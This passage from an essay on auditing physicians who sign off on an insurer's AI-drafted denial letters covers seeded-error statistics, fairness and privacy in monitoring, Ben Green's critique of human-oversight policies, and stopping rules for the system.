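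Each physician could get one seeded letter a day. Six letters take 36 minutes, which fits into the physicians' spare time if the blind reviews are reduced to match. A much higher rate would distort the results, because with three a day a physician would see nearly twice as many wrong letters as usual and might become more careful.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose a physician misses a share *p* of errors. The chance that she catches all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets that chance to 5%:

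```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

For 60 errors this gives 4.9%, and for 10 errors 25.9%. The last column applies the result to the 20 wrong letters that the insurer's AI is assumed to write each day, if all the physicians were that bad:

| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Wrong letters sent each day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5.2 |
| 20 | 14% | 2.8 |
| 60 | 5% | 1.0 |
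| 300 | 1% | 0.2 |

A perfect score on 10 errors is therefore weak evidence that a physician misses few errors. But 10 errors are enough to identify a physician who doesn't read the letters at all. A physician who catches 60% of errors would miss all ten only about once in 10,000 tests, and even one who catches a third would miss all ten less than 2% of the time. At one seeded letter a day, the insurer can learn within two weeks whether a physician is approving letters without reading them, but it needs about three months to show that a physician misses few errors.

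Most physicians won't have a perfect score. If one misses 3 of 60, her measured miss rate is 5%, but her true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. If she catches 36 of 60, the result fits the 60% catch rate assumed so far, though her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%.

Combining the results hides differences between people. If all six physicians catch 10 out of 10 errors, the insurer has 60 catches and can conclude that the group's average miss rate is probably below 5%. One of the six could still be missing a quarter of errors, since a physician with that miss rate has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row.

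These bounds apply only to mistakes like the seeded ones. If the auditor seeds only wrong dates, a perfect score doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch missing exceptions. If the auditor divides 60 errors equally among four types, there are only 15 of each, and the bound for each type rises to 18%. The insurer should probably concentrate on omissions and wrong clauses, because other software can check dates.

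### Fairness and privacy

Monitoring can make reviews worse if the insurer rewards speed. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on claims. One of them, Debby Day, found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. Day says the way to hit your numbers was to "deny, deny, deny", and that her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

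The insurer can use review times to find signatures entered too quickly for a real review, but it shouldn't rank physicians by speed or base their pay on it. The person who sets the physicians' workload shouldn't run the audit, because a low catch rate may result from the workload that person set. If catch rates fall on days when each physician gets 90 letters, the insurer should add physicians rather than warn the slowest one.

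Some careful reviewers will be flagged by chance. Suppose the auditor flags a physician whenever a careful reviewer would get her result only 5% of the time. With six careful physicians, each monthly round has a 26% chance of flagging at least one, and at least one flag over twelve rounds is almost certain. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation and a second test. The physician should see the letters she missed and be able to explain, for example, that she considered an error immaterial. This is especially important because named reviewers already tend to take the blame for a system's failures.

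The insurer should tell physicians in advance what it records and that some letters contain deliberate errors, without saying which. It doesn't need a webcam or eye tracking. Detailed logs of what a physician opened are personal data under the GDPR if the insurer operates in the EU, and they are intrusive anywhere. The insurer could delete most of the logs after a few months, but a physician may want them later to prove that she read a disputed letter. Letting her keep a copy with her receipts would partly solve this.

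### Ben Green's objection

These tests assume that human review is worth fixing. The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, which lets both the agency and the vendor escape responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

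Whether imperfect review helps depends on what the insurer would do without it. If the insurer would use the AI anyway, review helps, because the physicians stop 12 of the 20 wrong letters that would otherwise go out each day. But for medical-necessity refusals in California, review is the reason the insurer can use the AI, so the reviewed system should be compared with physicians who decide the claims themselves. If those physicians made mistakes in 1% of letters, 4 wrong letters would go out each day instead of 8, and the reviewed system would be worse even though every letter had a receipt.

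Another reply is that a required signature gives outsiders someone to question. This seems right. Stephan's testimony helped expose robo-signing because his name was on the affidavits, and investigators could count Cigna's denials by doctor. But this helped only after many people had already faced foreclosure or paid their bills.

Better design can also improve review, as the experiment with accuracy warnings showed. Green's proposal allows for this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works. The seeded tests in this section could provide that evidence, but they could also show that a person isn't the best check. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

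The cases support Green's concern about legitimacy more than his doubts about what people can do. Stephan had 1.5 minutes per document, so his failure doesn't show what he could have caught with an hour. His employer gave him a workload that made reading nearly impossible, yet still presented his signature to courts as evidence that someone knew the facts. An auditor could have discovered this without monitoring him, by dividing his working hours by the number of documents. The insurer's auditor should do the same calculation first.

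Before it starts using the AI for a type of letter, the insurer could also decide which results would make it stop. For example, if its physicians catch fewer than 30 of 60 seeded omissions, it could go back to having them decide exclusion claims themselves. It should give that rule to its regulator in advance, since it will be tempted to lower the threshold once the system is saving money.
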